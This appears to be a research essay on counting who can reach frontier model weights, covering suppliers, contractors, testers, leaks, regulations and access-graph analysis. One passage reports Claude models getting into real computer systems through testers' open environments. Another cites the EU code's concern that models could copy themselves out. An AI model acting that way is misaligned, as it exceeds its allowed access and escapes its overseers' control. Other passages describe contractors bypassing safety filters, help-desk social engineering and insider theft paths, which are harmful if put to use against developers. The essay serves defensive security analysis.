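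Counting organizations fits how these attacks work, because all of a supplier's code reaches the developer through the same few releases. The risk therefore depends much more on how well the supplier guards its release process than on how many people it employs. Nvidia could hire another 10,000 people in marketing, for example, without much changing the risk to the weights.

This count is also easy to get wrong by including only the people with authority to sign a release. At SolarWinds, those people did their job honestly, but hackers had changed the build server. The server's administrators would therefore have belonged in the count too, for the same reason as the owners of a developer's own build system.

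Having few people who can release software can also be a warning sign. Two people could release xz, one of whom was the attacker, and hardly anyone else was checking the code. A large company where 20 people could start a release, but several had to approve each one, would look worse than xz in a simple count but be far harder to subvert.

Open-source maintainers may outnumber the people who release software at companies. If the machines also load 300 open-source libraries with two maintainers each, that is 600 people, four times as many as at the 30 companies. The total will be lower because some people maintain several libraries. The developer will never have heard of most of them.

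Whether a library's maintainer has access depends on how the developer installs updates. If the developer froze the library at last year's version, the maintainer can't change the developer's copy today. A company that waited two days before installing each new version of LiteLLM would have avoided the malicious ones. The same wait would not have helped against the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks.

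A sensible count would therefore list suppliers by name, separately from the total for people, and include the number of releasers wherever the supplier will disclose it. For most suppliers that number will be a guess, and adding an estimated 150 releasers to 40 identified employees would give a total that nobody could check.

### Contractors, by what they can touch

Unlike suppliers, contractors get a building pass or a login from the developer or a company it hires. Whether they count as access holders depends more on what that pass or login lets them reach than on their job titles.

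| Contractor | What they can touch | Could one of them take the weights alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center maintenance | Power, cooling and sometimes the servers themselves | Rarely, because it takes a skilled attack on a running machine |
| On-site IT and help desks | Staff laptops, passwords and security keys | Yes, if they can take over the login of someone who could |
| Data labellers | The model's answers | No, unless a flaw gives them much more than they are meant to have |
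| Outside testers | Usually the model's answers, occasionally its internals | Only if they receive the weights in a form they can copy |

Electricians and cooling engineers have no reason to open a server, but the server manufacturer's engineers do open them, and may connect a laptop to a port that can restart the machine or load new firmware. Their access is much like that of a cloud provider's technicians, except that their visits are shorter and someone may be watching them.

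IT contractors are easier to underestimate. The cleaning products maker Clorox suffered a damaging cyberattack in 2023 and later sued Cognizant, the company that ran its help desk. According to the lawsuit, a hacker phoned the desk and asked for an employee's password, and the agent provided it without checking who was calling. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity. Such a call would achieve less at an AI developer that requires a hardware key as well as a password, unless the help desk can register a replacement key.

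A help desk of 40 contractors would add all 40 to the count if they can all reset the login of an engineer who is allowed to copy the weights, but none if the developer handles those few logins separately.

### Fifty thousand people who could query a model

Data labellers rate a model's answers, write better ones or try to provoke bad ones, and the developer uses the results in training. They are probably the largest group of contractors at any frontier developer and the group with the least access to weights.

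The Next Web reports that Anthropic left the vetting of the roughly 50,000 people on its feedback platforms to outside vendors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out people seeking chemical or biological weapons. It wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of them, and that a red-teaming role, in which people try to make the model misbehave, would have been enough.

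These people did not have effective access to the weights. If they had, Anthropic's security would be hopeless. The incident with the API key shows why the difference matters. The labelling contractors caught in April 2026 had used Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology, which is a serious failure. But Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, after which the key was useless. The contractors had reached no customer data and could keep only the answers they had saved. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from running the model.

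The press reported similar access to Mythos Preview that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a group of users from an online forum, one of whom worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used that member's credentials and found the model with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, the company affected by the LiteLLM attack. Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside*, a less reliable source, reports that the stolen data revealed how Anthropic names new model environments, so the group could work out the model's address. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment.

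The two accounts may describe the same incident. Both involve a vendor, the same model and the same month, but one is about labelling contractors who obtained an API key and the other is about a testing contractor's login.

If the press reports are right, a malicious version of a free software library led to a breach at one contractor, which helped outsiders use a login from another contractor. No count of access holders would have included everyone in that chain. Even so, the outsiders could only query a model and could not reach its weights.

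News reports don't always distinguish these two kinds of access. Fortune (2026) described the model as "leaked". It quoted David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access at the 40 or so companies Anthropic had offered the model to. His estimate is plausible, since 50 people at each company would make 2,000. But it is an estimate of how many people could query the model, so using it in a calculation about stolen weights would be a bad mistake.

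However, someone who can send a model enough queries can train another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. Mowshowitz considers this by far the most worrying thing the contractors could have done with Mythos Preview. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through ordinary customer access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert count distillation as model theft, so by their definition any labeller could potentially steal a model.

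That definition is too broad for a count of people who can reach the weights. Distillation produces a new model that has different weights and may be much weaker than the original. It requires many queries, which the developer can look for, and any paying customer can attempt it, not just contractors. Anyone estimating how fast a model's abilities will spread should include distillation, but as a separate risk with its own count.

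### What outside testers get

Developers increasingly let other organizations test their models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. These include METR and Apollo Research, which specialize in such tests, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models in two years. Hurel and colleagues sort the access that independent testers can have into three levels:

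- **Black-box access** lets testers send queries and read the answers, with only basic documentation.
- **Grey-box access** adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Testers may also be able to fine-tune it.
- **White-box access** includes the weights, the architecture, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

Only the highest level of access gives testers the weights. But Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft by type of access instead of by level, and their categories are too coarse for counting who can reach the weights. They rate the risk as medium for people who only send queries, because of distillation, and high for people who can read a model's internals. The high-risk category includes testers who can read every weight and could perhaps take the model, but also testers who can't take it because they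 see only a few of the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text.

Their ratings, which they call indicative, come from Google-supported workshops and consultations with 39 experts. None of their example incidents involves a professional tester stealing weights. That may be because testers are trustworthy, or because so few of them have had access to weights. Hurel and colleagues note that some large developers allow almost no outside access to unreleased models.

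Anthropic's rules for testers suggest that black-box access is still normal for the riskiest tests. In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sealed environment that, by default, connects only to the model's API. The weights stay with Anthropic, so people who test under these rules don't add to the number who can reach them. Anthropic introduced the rules after three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because somebody had left internet access open in an outside tester's environment, so testers can evidently cause harm without having the weights.

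That could change under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits its signatories to give independent testers "sufficient access". This can include a model's internal components where appropriate. Nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. If it comes to include the weights, the number of additional access holders will depend on where the testers work. Hurel and colleagues recommend an environment that lets nothing out, where a tester could read the weights but would need help to remove them. If the testing organization received its own copy, its administrators and backup operators would also count as access holders.

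### Partners who receive the weights

Both of the known leaks of leading models began with a developer that deliberately gave the weights to outsiders.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted the files on BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files. The largest model had 65 billion weights, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second could download in about three hours. The poster was probably an approved recipient or someone who got the files from one, but nobody has publicly confirmed who it was.

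Hurel and colleagues classify this as an accidental exposure, caused by human and technical errors and inadequate protection. That seems wrong for the person who posted the files, presumably on purpose, but it describes Meta's part better. Meta checked who was asking, but nothing prevented anyone it approved from passing on the files. Every recipient therefore had effective access alone. Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA but not how many it had approved.

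In the Mistral leak of January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face. It performed so well that people suspected it was an unreleased Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had watermarked the copy, which may have helped to trace it. The model was not as good as GPT-4, which is perhaps why RAND counts the case only as "arguably" a leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

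These cases complicate the advice to count suppliers as organizations. A supplier's staff can reach the weights only through a release they all share. But at a partner that holds a copy, each person who can open the file can act separately, so the number of people matters. Mistral presumably knew which customers had its model, but it has never mentioned having a list of the employees at each customer who could copy the file.

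No later leak of a leading model's weights appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because both known leakers wanted everyone to have the files, whereas a spy or a competitor would use them quietly. The lack of public leaks may also reflect a change in practice, since the developers of the strongest closed models now mostly let partners query them instead of giving them copies.

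Some outside organizations do have a model's weights on their own hardware. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Staff at these laboratories have passed much stricter checks than Meta's applicants did. Most of the scientists only need to send the model questions, so the people to count are Venado's administrators and anyone who can restore its backups. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on servers in a customer's own building, even without an internet connection, and relies on confidential computing to keep the customer from reading the weights.

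## How do laws and other industries decide who counts?

Long before model weights were a concern, regulators had to decide who counted as having access to weapon designs, payment card numbers and the controls of nuclear reactors. Their answers differed mainly because some wanted to know whom to punish after a leak and others whom to check beforehand.

A hypothetical storage administrator at an AI developer shows how laws and industries differ on who counts. Her permissions let her open the files that hold the weights, though she has never done so. She is a Brazilian citizen working in California on a visa, which matters mostly under export law.

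### Export law waits until someone looks

Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person can count as an export even if it happens inside the United States. The State Department runs the rules for weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs those for technology with both civilian and military uses. Both sets of rules depend on a "release", which happens when a foreign person actually learns something about the technology.

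While the Department of State was revising its definitions, a commenter asked whether the ability to open a file counted as a release. The department replied in *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) that "theoretical or potential access to technical data is not a release". A release occurs only if a foreigner actually accesses the data, and whoever provided the access is then the exporter. The law firm Steptoe called this a notable change because the department had long treated theoretical access as an export. If model weights had been on the department's list, the storage administrator would have stopped counting in 2016 unless she had opened them, even though her permissions stayed the same.

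BIS took the same position in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), reasoning that potential access can't be a release because, by definition, it doesn't reveal anything.

Encryption further narrows who counts. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, a company can send or store unclassified technology abroad without it counting as an export if the data stays encrypted to a recognized standard from sender to recipient, no third party has the means of decrypting it, and the company does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Someone who can reach only the encrypted file has not received the technology. This rule fits an encrypted backup well but not an inference server, which has to decrypt the weights.

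BIS's first draft treated handing over a decryption key as an export in its own right, and companies objected that this would turn every password into a controlled item. Under the final version, giving someone "access information", such as a decryption key or password, requires "a comparable authorization" to giving them the data, if the giver knows that an unauthorized release would result (BIS, 2016). A person who uses a password to get the data needs authorization whether or not they knew the data was controlled.

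So an encrypted file and its key matter little to BIS until one person can combine them. This is close to the idea of a minimal coalition, and it's the part of export law most worth borrowing.

State adopted similar provisions in 2019, which may have made its earlier answer less clear. An article in the National Law Review warned that the new definition of "release" was very broad. Commenters had pointed out that a company might break the rule by accidentally giving a foreigner's account the credentials for an encrypted drive, even if that person never opened the drive or knew about the credentials. The article noted State's earlier assurance about theoretical access but still advised companies to be careful. Under the broad reading, the storage administrator could count again even if they hadn't looked at anything.

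Even without this uncertainty, export law would be a poor guide to counting, because its purpose is to establish whether a transfer took place and who is to blame. BIS explained that when a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker caused the release and the "unwitting victim" did not. That seems right for deciding whom to fine, but someone estimating the chance of a leak needs to count the people whose accounts a hacker could use. Export law also leaves out citizens. If the storage administrator became an American, her reading the weights would not count as an export, but she would be just as able to steal them.

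The rules may hardly apply to weights now anyway. In January 2025, BIS created an export classification for the weights of some advanced models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it never enforced that rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the classification for weights ended on November 19, 2026. Secret weights probably now fall into a residual category for technology that is subject to BIS's rules but not on its control list. Technology in that category usually needs no license, except for embargoed countries and blacklisted recipients.

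### Rules that start from what a person could do

PCI DSS, the card companies' security standard, isn't a law, but shops and banks that handle cards have to follow it under their contracts. It covers the systems and people that store, process or transmit card data, and also those that "could impact the security" of that data. A login server that has never held a card number is therefore included, because anyone who controls it can get into the systems that do hold card numbers.

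The storage administrator clearly counts under this test. So would most other developer staff with indirect routes to the weights, including the owners of the build system and the help desk that replaces security keys. Companies must confirm at least once a year what the standard covers, and must review user accounts, including those of outside vendors, every six months. A vendor that stores only encrypted card data and can't decrypt it may be able to exclude that data from the standard's scope. The card industry and BIS therefore agree about encryption, though they start from opposite positions.

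"Could impact" has no natural stopping point, because on a badly divided network almost any laptop could affect almost any server. In practice, this breadth has had a useful side effect. Complying is expensive, so companies isolate their card systems from everything else to shrink the part of the business that the standard covers. An AI developer that had to count everyone who could affect the weights would have a similar incentive to isolate them.

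The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to protect sensitive but unclassified information, classifies equipment rather than people. One category covers equipment that "can, but are not intended to" handle such information because of company policy. A workstation from which the storage administrator could open protected files, but isn't supposed to, would fit this category. The contractor has to list such equipment and explain how it manages the risk. At the scheme's highest level, assessors in effect disregard the policy and treat the equipment as if it did hold the information.

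CMMC also covers outside service providers, which it defines as "external people, technology, or facilities" that supply IT or security services. They count if they handle the protected information on their own systems, or if they handle security data such as logs and passwords. Under the second condition, a help desk contractor who has never seen a protected document would count.

A cloud provider that holds the information needs approval under FedRAMP, a government program, or an equivalent approval. Microsoft's government cloud had such approval when it relied on digital escorts, so approval doesn't guarantee that a customer knows which of the provider's staff can do what.

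Nuclear plants are probably the closest precedent for an AI developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 access rule required plants to vet anyone allowed to walk unescorted into their protected areas, as well as people whose duties let them act "by electronic means, either on site or remotely" in ways that could harm the plant's safety or security. Vetting included a background investigation and a psychological assessment, and colleagues had to report worrying behavior afterwards. Plants had to repeat some checks every three years, instead of every five, for people with administrative control over their computer networks.

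A network administrator needed vetting if the job made it possible to interfere with a reactor, whether the plant or a contractor paid the salary. No one had to show that the administrator had ever interfered or meant to. Applied to weights, the same test would include the storage administrator and an engineer at a cloud provider who could change the software on the developer's servers. Few people at a plant need vetting for remote access because the plant can keep its most important controls off outside networks, but a company that serves a model to customers all over the world can't do that with every copy of the weights.

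### Eligible for secrets, or able to read them

The federal government's secrecy rules most directly contradict its export law, because they would count the storage administrator and export law does not. A presidential order on classified information defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". If she did the same job on a classified network, she would have access from her first day, even if she never opened a file. She would need to become a US citizen first, since foreigners generally can't get a clearance.

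Clearance statistics also separate two groups that people often conflate when arguing about AI developers. In its reports to Congress, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence distinguishes people who are eligible for access to secrets from people who are "in access", meaning that they are eligible and their current job uses that eligibility. In October 2015, about 4.2 million people were eligible, but many were not in access, for example because they had moved to a job that didn't involve secrets.

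An engineer who can request the weights but doesn't have permission today is roughly like an eligible person. Publishing figures for both groups, as the government has done, is better than arguing over which is the real number.

Clearance totals are good evidence of how many people the government trusts, but they show very little about how much each person could take, because they count everyone equally. Edward Snowden was one cleared contractor among millions, and the totals did not reflect how much his job let him access.

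### What the AI rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific of the AI rules, though it binds only the companies that sign it. It asks signatories to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or "might reasonably obtain", read or write access to unreleased weights. It also asks for checks on people who might obtain access to the systems that manage access to the weights. These checks clearly cover the storage administrator and the administrator who runs the permission system.

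The code also asks companies to limit how many people can reach the weights through interfaces that don't protect against copying, but unlike RAND, it sets no maximum. And it counts AI models as possible insiders, since signatories must guard against models copying themselves out.

How far "reasonably" stretches is anyone's guess, and the code doesn't settle whether a cloud provider's employee is a contractor at all.

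California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". That phrase excludes no one, so it doesn't help decide whom to count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has substantially the same text. Both laws require developers to follow the framework they publish but set no minimum standard for it. A developer could apparently comply with a framework that openly made no attempt to stop its most trusted staff from changing or transferring the weights without authorization.

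SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorized access to weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If the storage administrator opened or copied the files without permission, the company wouldn't have to report it on that ground until someone was hurt or killed as a result.

Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and sets security requirements for its partners by contract. Vendors that host its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. These terms bind the vendor as a company and may well reduce the risk from its staff, but they don't require anyone to count the employees who could reach the weights.

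A more demanding rule could come from the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. As of early December, there was no published standard to compare with the others.

| Rule | Does the storage administrator count? | Must anyone report a number of people? | Are partners' staff covered? |
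|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Only once she opens the files, on State's 2016 reading | No | Yes, if they are foreigners |
| Payment card standard | Yes | No, but companies must review accounts and list their service providers | Yes, if they could affect card data |
| CMMC | Her equipment does | No, only an inventory of equipment | Yes, if they handle the information or security data |
| Nuclear access rule | Yes | No | Yes |
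| Clearance statistics | Yes, on a classified network | Yes, for the whole government | Contractors are included |
| EU code of practice | Yes | No | Contractors are, but cloud staff are a gray area |
| SB 53 and RAISE | The laws don't specify | No | Only as possible attackers |

### A proposal to count people by tier

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) may contain the first detailed plan for getting such numbers from AI developers. The guide, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is a template for reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. Delaney and colleagues designed it to satisfy the European, Californian and New York rules at once, and they acknowledge that it goes beyond the legal minimum, particularly on insiders.

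They want developers to give regulators approximate counts of the employees and contractors at each tier of access. Their example tiers are people who can query an internal model, people who can fine-tune it, and people who can access the weights. The last tier includes people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a developer might otherwise forget. They also want a separate count of everyone who can use a version of the model with weaker safety filters.

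Splitting the count this way would keep the roughly 50,000 people who could only query Anthropic's models from obscuring the number of people with access to the weights.

Delaney and colleagues also propose that developers update the counts in routine quarterly reports, even when little else has changed. A regulator who learns that 60 people have access to the weights can't do much with the figure, because nobody knows whether 60 is too many. If the next three reports list 75, 110 and 160 people, the regulator can ask why the number is growing.

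The counts would go into a confidential annex, along with all other information about insiders. Delaney and colleagues worry that details of who qualifies for access and how the company vets and monitors its staff could give malicious insiders a "roadmap". They compare the annex to reports from penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. Companies rarely publish those reports.

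This is a strong argument for hiding the monitoring arrangements but a weaker one for hiding rounded totals, because a spy can't learn whom to approach from a rounded total. Confidentiality may still have a practical advantage, because a company that expects press coverage of its number has a reason to define access in a way that makes the number look better.

The larger weakness is that the form can leave out people with access. The proposal covers "employees and contractors" but doesn't mention staff at cloud providers or suppliers. Delaney and colleagues exclude outside hackers unless they work with an insider, because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. But an engineer who maintains the software on a rented server is neither an outside hacker nor, in the usual sense, the developer's contractor. A developer with weights at five hosts could complete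 the form accurately and still omit all the hosts' staff. By the earlier rough estimate, 100 to 1,000 of those staff could take the weights with help from a few others.

The tiers are also based on permissions. Suppose a developer has 60 people with permission to open the weights, including the storage administrator, and 12 more who could grant themselves that permission within minutes. The 60 would appear on the form, but the 12 would not. If the regulator asked for people who "might reasonably obtain" access, as the EU code does for background checks, the count would be 72.

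## How can the access holders be counted systematically?

To report all 72 people in that example, and not just the 60 with permission, a developer would first have to find the other 12. Asking each team for names would probably miss them, because the people who run the backups may not know who has the keys, and the people who manage permissions may not think of themselves as having access to the weights.

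Security specialists handle this problem with an **access graph**, a diagram of people, accounts and systems in which arrows show who can control or read what. They use a graph because, as John Lambert of Microsoft put it, "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs" (quoted in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Ngo's 2026 doctoral thesis on protecting company networks).

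### From the copies back to people

For model weights, the count takes four steps:

1. **List every copy**, including checkpoints, backups, and copies at cloud providers and partners. Note whether each is complete and whether it is encrypted.
2. **Work backward from each copy.** Draw an arrow to it from every account, group and program that can read it. Then find out who can control those, for example by adding members to the group, resetting a login or changing the program's code, and draw arrows from them as well. Continue until a round of questions turns up nobody new.
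3. **Replace accounts with people.** An engineer may have an ordinary account, an administrator's account and the password to an emergency account, but she is one person. Follow each service account to the people who control it. AI agents with access of their own go into their separate tally.
4. **Record who can act alone and which minimal coalitions exist**, such as a backup operator and a key holder.

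For example, one arrow runs from the administrator who maintains the permission system to the group allowed to copy the weights, and another runs from that group to the weights file.

Some steps require two things at once, such as an encrypted backup and its key, or a code change and a colleague's approval. An ordinary arrow from each backup operator to the weights would make every operator seem able to act alone, but with no arrow the operators would be left out of the count. The graph needs a junction that can be passed only when one person holds both parts or two people combine them.

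Effective access has no natural boundary, so whoever draws the graph needs a rule for when to include an arrow. One workable rule is to include an arrow only for what a person could do within a week, using powers their job already gives them and no undiscovered software flaw. Another developer might choose a month, so the total means little unless the rule is reported with it.

The chains should lead to a usable copy of the weights rather than to permission to read them. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguished two ways for information to reach someone who had no right to it. In a "de jure" transfer, the person acquires the authority to read it. In a "de facto" transfer, the person gets the information, usually as a copy and with other people's help, without necessarily acquiring that authority. For example, an engineer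 has the weights if an accomplice puts them on a shared disk, even though the permission system still denies her access to the original file.

### Why no procedure works for every system

Permissions change as people use them. For example, an administrator might add an account to a group, which lets the new member change a program that can read a file. So a count has to include everyone who could get the weights after some series of permitted changes. Ideally, software could work this out from any company's permission rules.

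Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no such software can exist. They described a permission system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table by checking whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adding or deleting rights, or creating or destroying users and files.

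Suppose a table contains only an owner, a colleague and the weights. The owner's cell for the weights contains "own", and the colleague's is empty. One command lets a file's owner give anyone the right to read it. If the owner uses it to give the colleague access to the weights, "read" appears in the colleague's cell. Harrison et al. call this a leak, which they define as any right entering a cell that didn't have it, whether or not anyone objects.

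An owner can always give access away, so checking whether a leak is possible is pointless while the owner is in the table. They therefore recommend deleting the trusted users first. Without the owner, the colleague can't get the right to read the weights. The same method helps with counting. Deleting everyone except one person shows what that person can reach alone, and deleting everyone except two people tests that pair.

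For the general proof, Harrison and colleagues showed that a permission system can imitate any computer program. They used a row of users as the memory, with each user standing for one cell and the user's rights for the symbol stored there. Each command carries out one step of the program and creates another user when the program needs more memory. They arranged the commands so that a certain right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever reach that state. A procedure that could always predict leaks would be able to tell, so it can't exist either.

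The proof depends on commands that can create new users without limit. If nobody can create anything, a procedure exists, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. They also found a procedure for systems in which every command makes a single change, but considered such systems too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected a mistake in the argument about how hard that special case is, which doesn't affect the general theorem.

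It may still be possible to count the people with access to a particular model. Harrison and colleagues proved that no single method works for every system, but they cautioned that this doesn't rule out analyzing any given one. In practice, the analyst has to describe the developer's permissions with rules simple enough that the question of who can gain access has an answer.

### Take and grant

The take-grant model, which computer scientists developed in response to that theorem, has such rules. Two of them do most of the work:

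- **Take:** if Alice has the "take" right over Bob, she can acquire any right Bob has.
- **Grant:** if Alice has the "grant" right over Bob, she can give him any right she has.

Users can also create new accounts, with whatever rights over them they like, and give up rights they hold.

If an engineer has the take right over a service account that can read the weights, she can take the account's read right and then read the weights herself. This is roughly what happens when a permission system lets engineers act as a service account.

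Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, found a quick test for systems in which every account belongs to an active user. A person can get the right to read the weights if somebody already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two, whichever way each arrow points.

To see why, suppose a manager can read the weights and has the take right over an assistant, who has no power over the manager. The assistant creates a new account and holds both take and grant rights over it. The manager takes the grant right from the assistant and uses it to give the account the right to read the weights. The assistant then takes that right from the account and can now read the weights too.

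The test's running time grows in proportion to the number of accounts and arrows, so a computer could run it on a large company's graph in seconds. But the test assumes that everyone in the chain cooperates, as the manager did. In most companies, some chain of arrows connects nearly everybody, so the test would count nearly everybody as having access. It is good for ruling people out, because if no chain connects a sales office to the weights, nobody there can get them under these rules, even with the whole company's help.

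### How many conspirators does a theft need?

A count of access holders is more useful if it shows how many people would have to help someone get the weights, rather than treating the whole company as one conspiracy. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) defines theft as acquiring a right that no existing holder grants away. A holder may still help in other ways, for instance after being deceived by the thief. The paper counts as a conspirator everyone who has to perform at least one action, whether the right is stolen or willingly shared.

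Snyder's method starts by finding the accounts that each user can take rights from or give rights to without help. Two users can cooperate directly if one can put a right somewhere that the other can take it from. Snyder then draws a new diagram with a line between every such pair. The smallest number of conspirators is the number of users on the shortest path from the would-be recipient to a user who already has the right or can take it without help.

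The engineer can take the right to read from a service account without an accomplice, so there is only one conspirator. The assistant needs the manager's help, so there are two. If an insider who can read the weights and an outsider who wants them can both give rights to a clerk, but neither can take rights from the clerk, then the clerk has to pass on the right to read. That makes three conspirators.

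*Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) extended the count from rights to information, and used it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft. A developer that kept dated copies of its access graph could do the same after a leak. Such a record might have helped Microsoft, which had to consider 46 explanations for its missing signing key.

Snyder's number gives only the size of the smallest conspiracy that could reach the weights, but a developer needs to know about all the small ones. The take-grant rules also can't require two people's consent, because each action uses rights that one person already has. They therefore can't represent a backup that needs a separate key or a code change that needs a reviewer.

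The commands of Harrison and colleagues can check several conditions at once, so they can express such requirements. The general problem is impossible to solve, but this version can be solved if the analyst fixes the list of accounts and systems and uses rules that only add access, because the number of possible additions is then finite. A computer can start with everything a chosen group controls, apply every rule whose conditions the group meets, add the results, and repeat until nothing changes. If the group then has a usable copy of the weights, it can take them.

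The computer then repeats this for each person, and for each pair in which neither person can act alone. A company of 3,000 people has about 4.5 million pairs, which are easy to check. Checking its roughly 4.5 billion groups of three is harder but still possible, especially since most employees have no arrows that lead close to the weights.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer draws its graph and finds six non-overlapping groups of people. Twelve researchers are on the named list. The other 62 people have jobs that give them part or all of what a thief would need to steal the weights.

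| Group | People | What they can do | Can act alone | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed readers | 12 | Read and copy the weights | 12 | 0 |
| Identity administrators | 4 | Add themselves to the list | 4 | 0 |
| Engineers | 30 | Any two can write and approve code that runs beside the weights | 0 | 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 |
| Backup operators | 5 | Copy an encrypted backup | 0 | 5 × 3 = 15, each with a key holder |
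| Cloud storage staff | 20 | Copy other encrypted files of the weights | 0 | 20 × 3 = 60, each with a key holder |
| Key holders | 3 | Decrypt the copies, but not reach them | 0 | In the two rows above |
| **Total** | **74** | | **16** | **510** |

The list has 12 people on it, but 16 can take the weights alone, and 74 can take them either alone or with one other person. A company could truthfully answer "How many people have access?" with any of these numbers.

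Of the 2,701 possible pairs among the 74 people, 1,558 could take the weights. But 1,048 of those pairs include at least one of the 16 people who could take them alone. The other 510 are minimal pairs, in which each person needs the other. A listed reader and a backup operator aren't a minimal pair, for example, because the reader doesn't need the operator.

Some much larger groups can't take the weights at all. For example, one engineer, all five backup operators and all 20 cloud storage staff make a group of 26, but none of them has a key or can approve the engineer's code. Neither the total of 74 nor an organization chart shows this.

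The number of pairs is a poor measure of danger. If the company gave one backup operator a key, that operator could act alone, but the number of minimal pairs would fall from 510 to 507. If it required three engineers for each code change instead of two, theft by that route would be harder, but the 435 pairs would become 4,060 groups of three. A developer should therefore report how many people can act alone and how many need one partner (16 and 58 here). It can then use the list of pairs, in which each key holder appears 25 times and each backup operator only three, to see where those numbers come from.

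The example is simple because each person has only one role. If one of the key holders were also a backup operator, the total would fall to 73 people, but the number who could act alone would rise to 17.

### What people have found in real networks

No AI developer appears to have published an access graph for its weights. Researchers have drawn similar graphs for other organizations and usually found many more paths than the organizations intended.

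The most detailed study is *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), in which three Microsoft employees examined how an intruder could spread through one large, unnamed organization. An intruder who takes over a computer can use the accounts of anyone logged in to it. Some of those accounts have administrator rights on other computers, so the intruder can take those over too and use the accounts of the people logged in there. *Heat-ray* calls this an identity snowball attack.

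They collected logins and permissions over eight and a half days in March 2007. The resulting graph had 197,631 computers, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, with about 4.5 million arrows between them. They then picked 1,000 computers at random from those used during that time. An intruder starting from any one of 981 of these could have gone on to take over more than 1,000 others.

That figure assumes people keep logging in to the same computers. Dunagan and colleagues also tried an assumption that favored the defenders, under which no login recurred and an intruder could use each one only when it happened. Starting from a typical computer, the intruder could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

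Heat-ray, the program they wrote, looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would cut the graph into pieces. It learns from an administrator's answers which changes would stop people from doing their jobs. In ten rounds it made 9,000 proposals, of which the researchers judged 1,745 practical. Removing those arrows from the graph reduced the 981 dangerous starting points to 41, and the process took less than three hours. Many of the most effective changes were mundane, such as removing administrator rights on some computers from groups with thousands of members.

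Simpler rules did much worse. When the researchers removed the administrator rights of 167 groups that combined many members with rights on many computers, more than 500 of the 1,000 starting points remained dangerous. When they also restricted powerful accounts to one computer each, more than 240 remained dangerous. Both rules deal with one account or group at a time, much as a named list does. This is good evidence that counting only the people with direct permission doesn't show how many have a path to something.

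The study is weaker evidence about access to an organization's best-guarded files. To protect confidentiality, Dunagan and colleagues didn't reveal how far beyond 1,000 computers an attack could spread, and 1,000 is only about 0.5% of the total. The data also come from one organization and are nearly 20 years old.

SpecterOps (2025), which sells software that draws such graphs and so has a commercial interest in the findings, gives a more recent figure. It claims that on average more than 70% of the users in a company's Active Directory have at least one path to "Tier Zero", the accounts and systems that control everything else. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and most large companies use it. Ngo cites a similar figure of about 70% from a 2025 report, but it probably has the same origin, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

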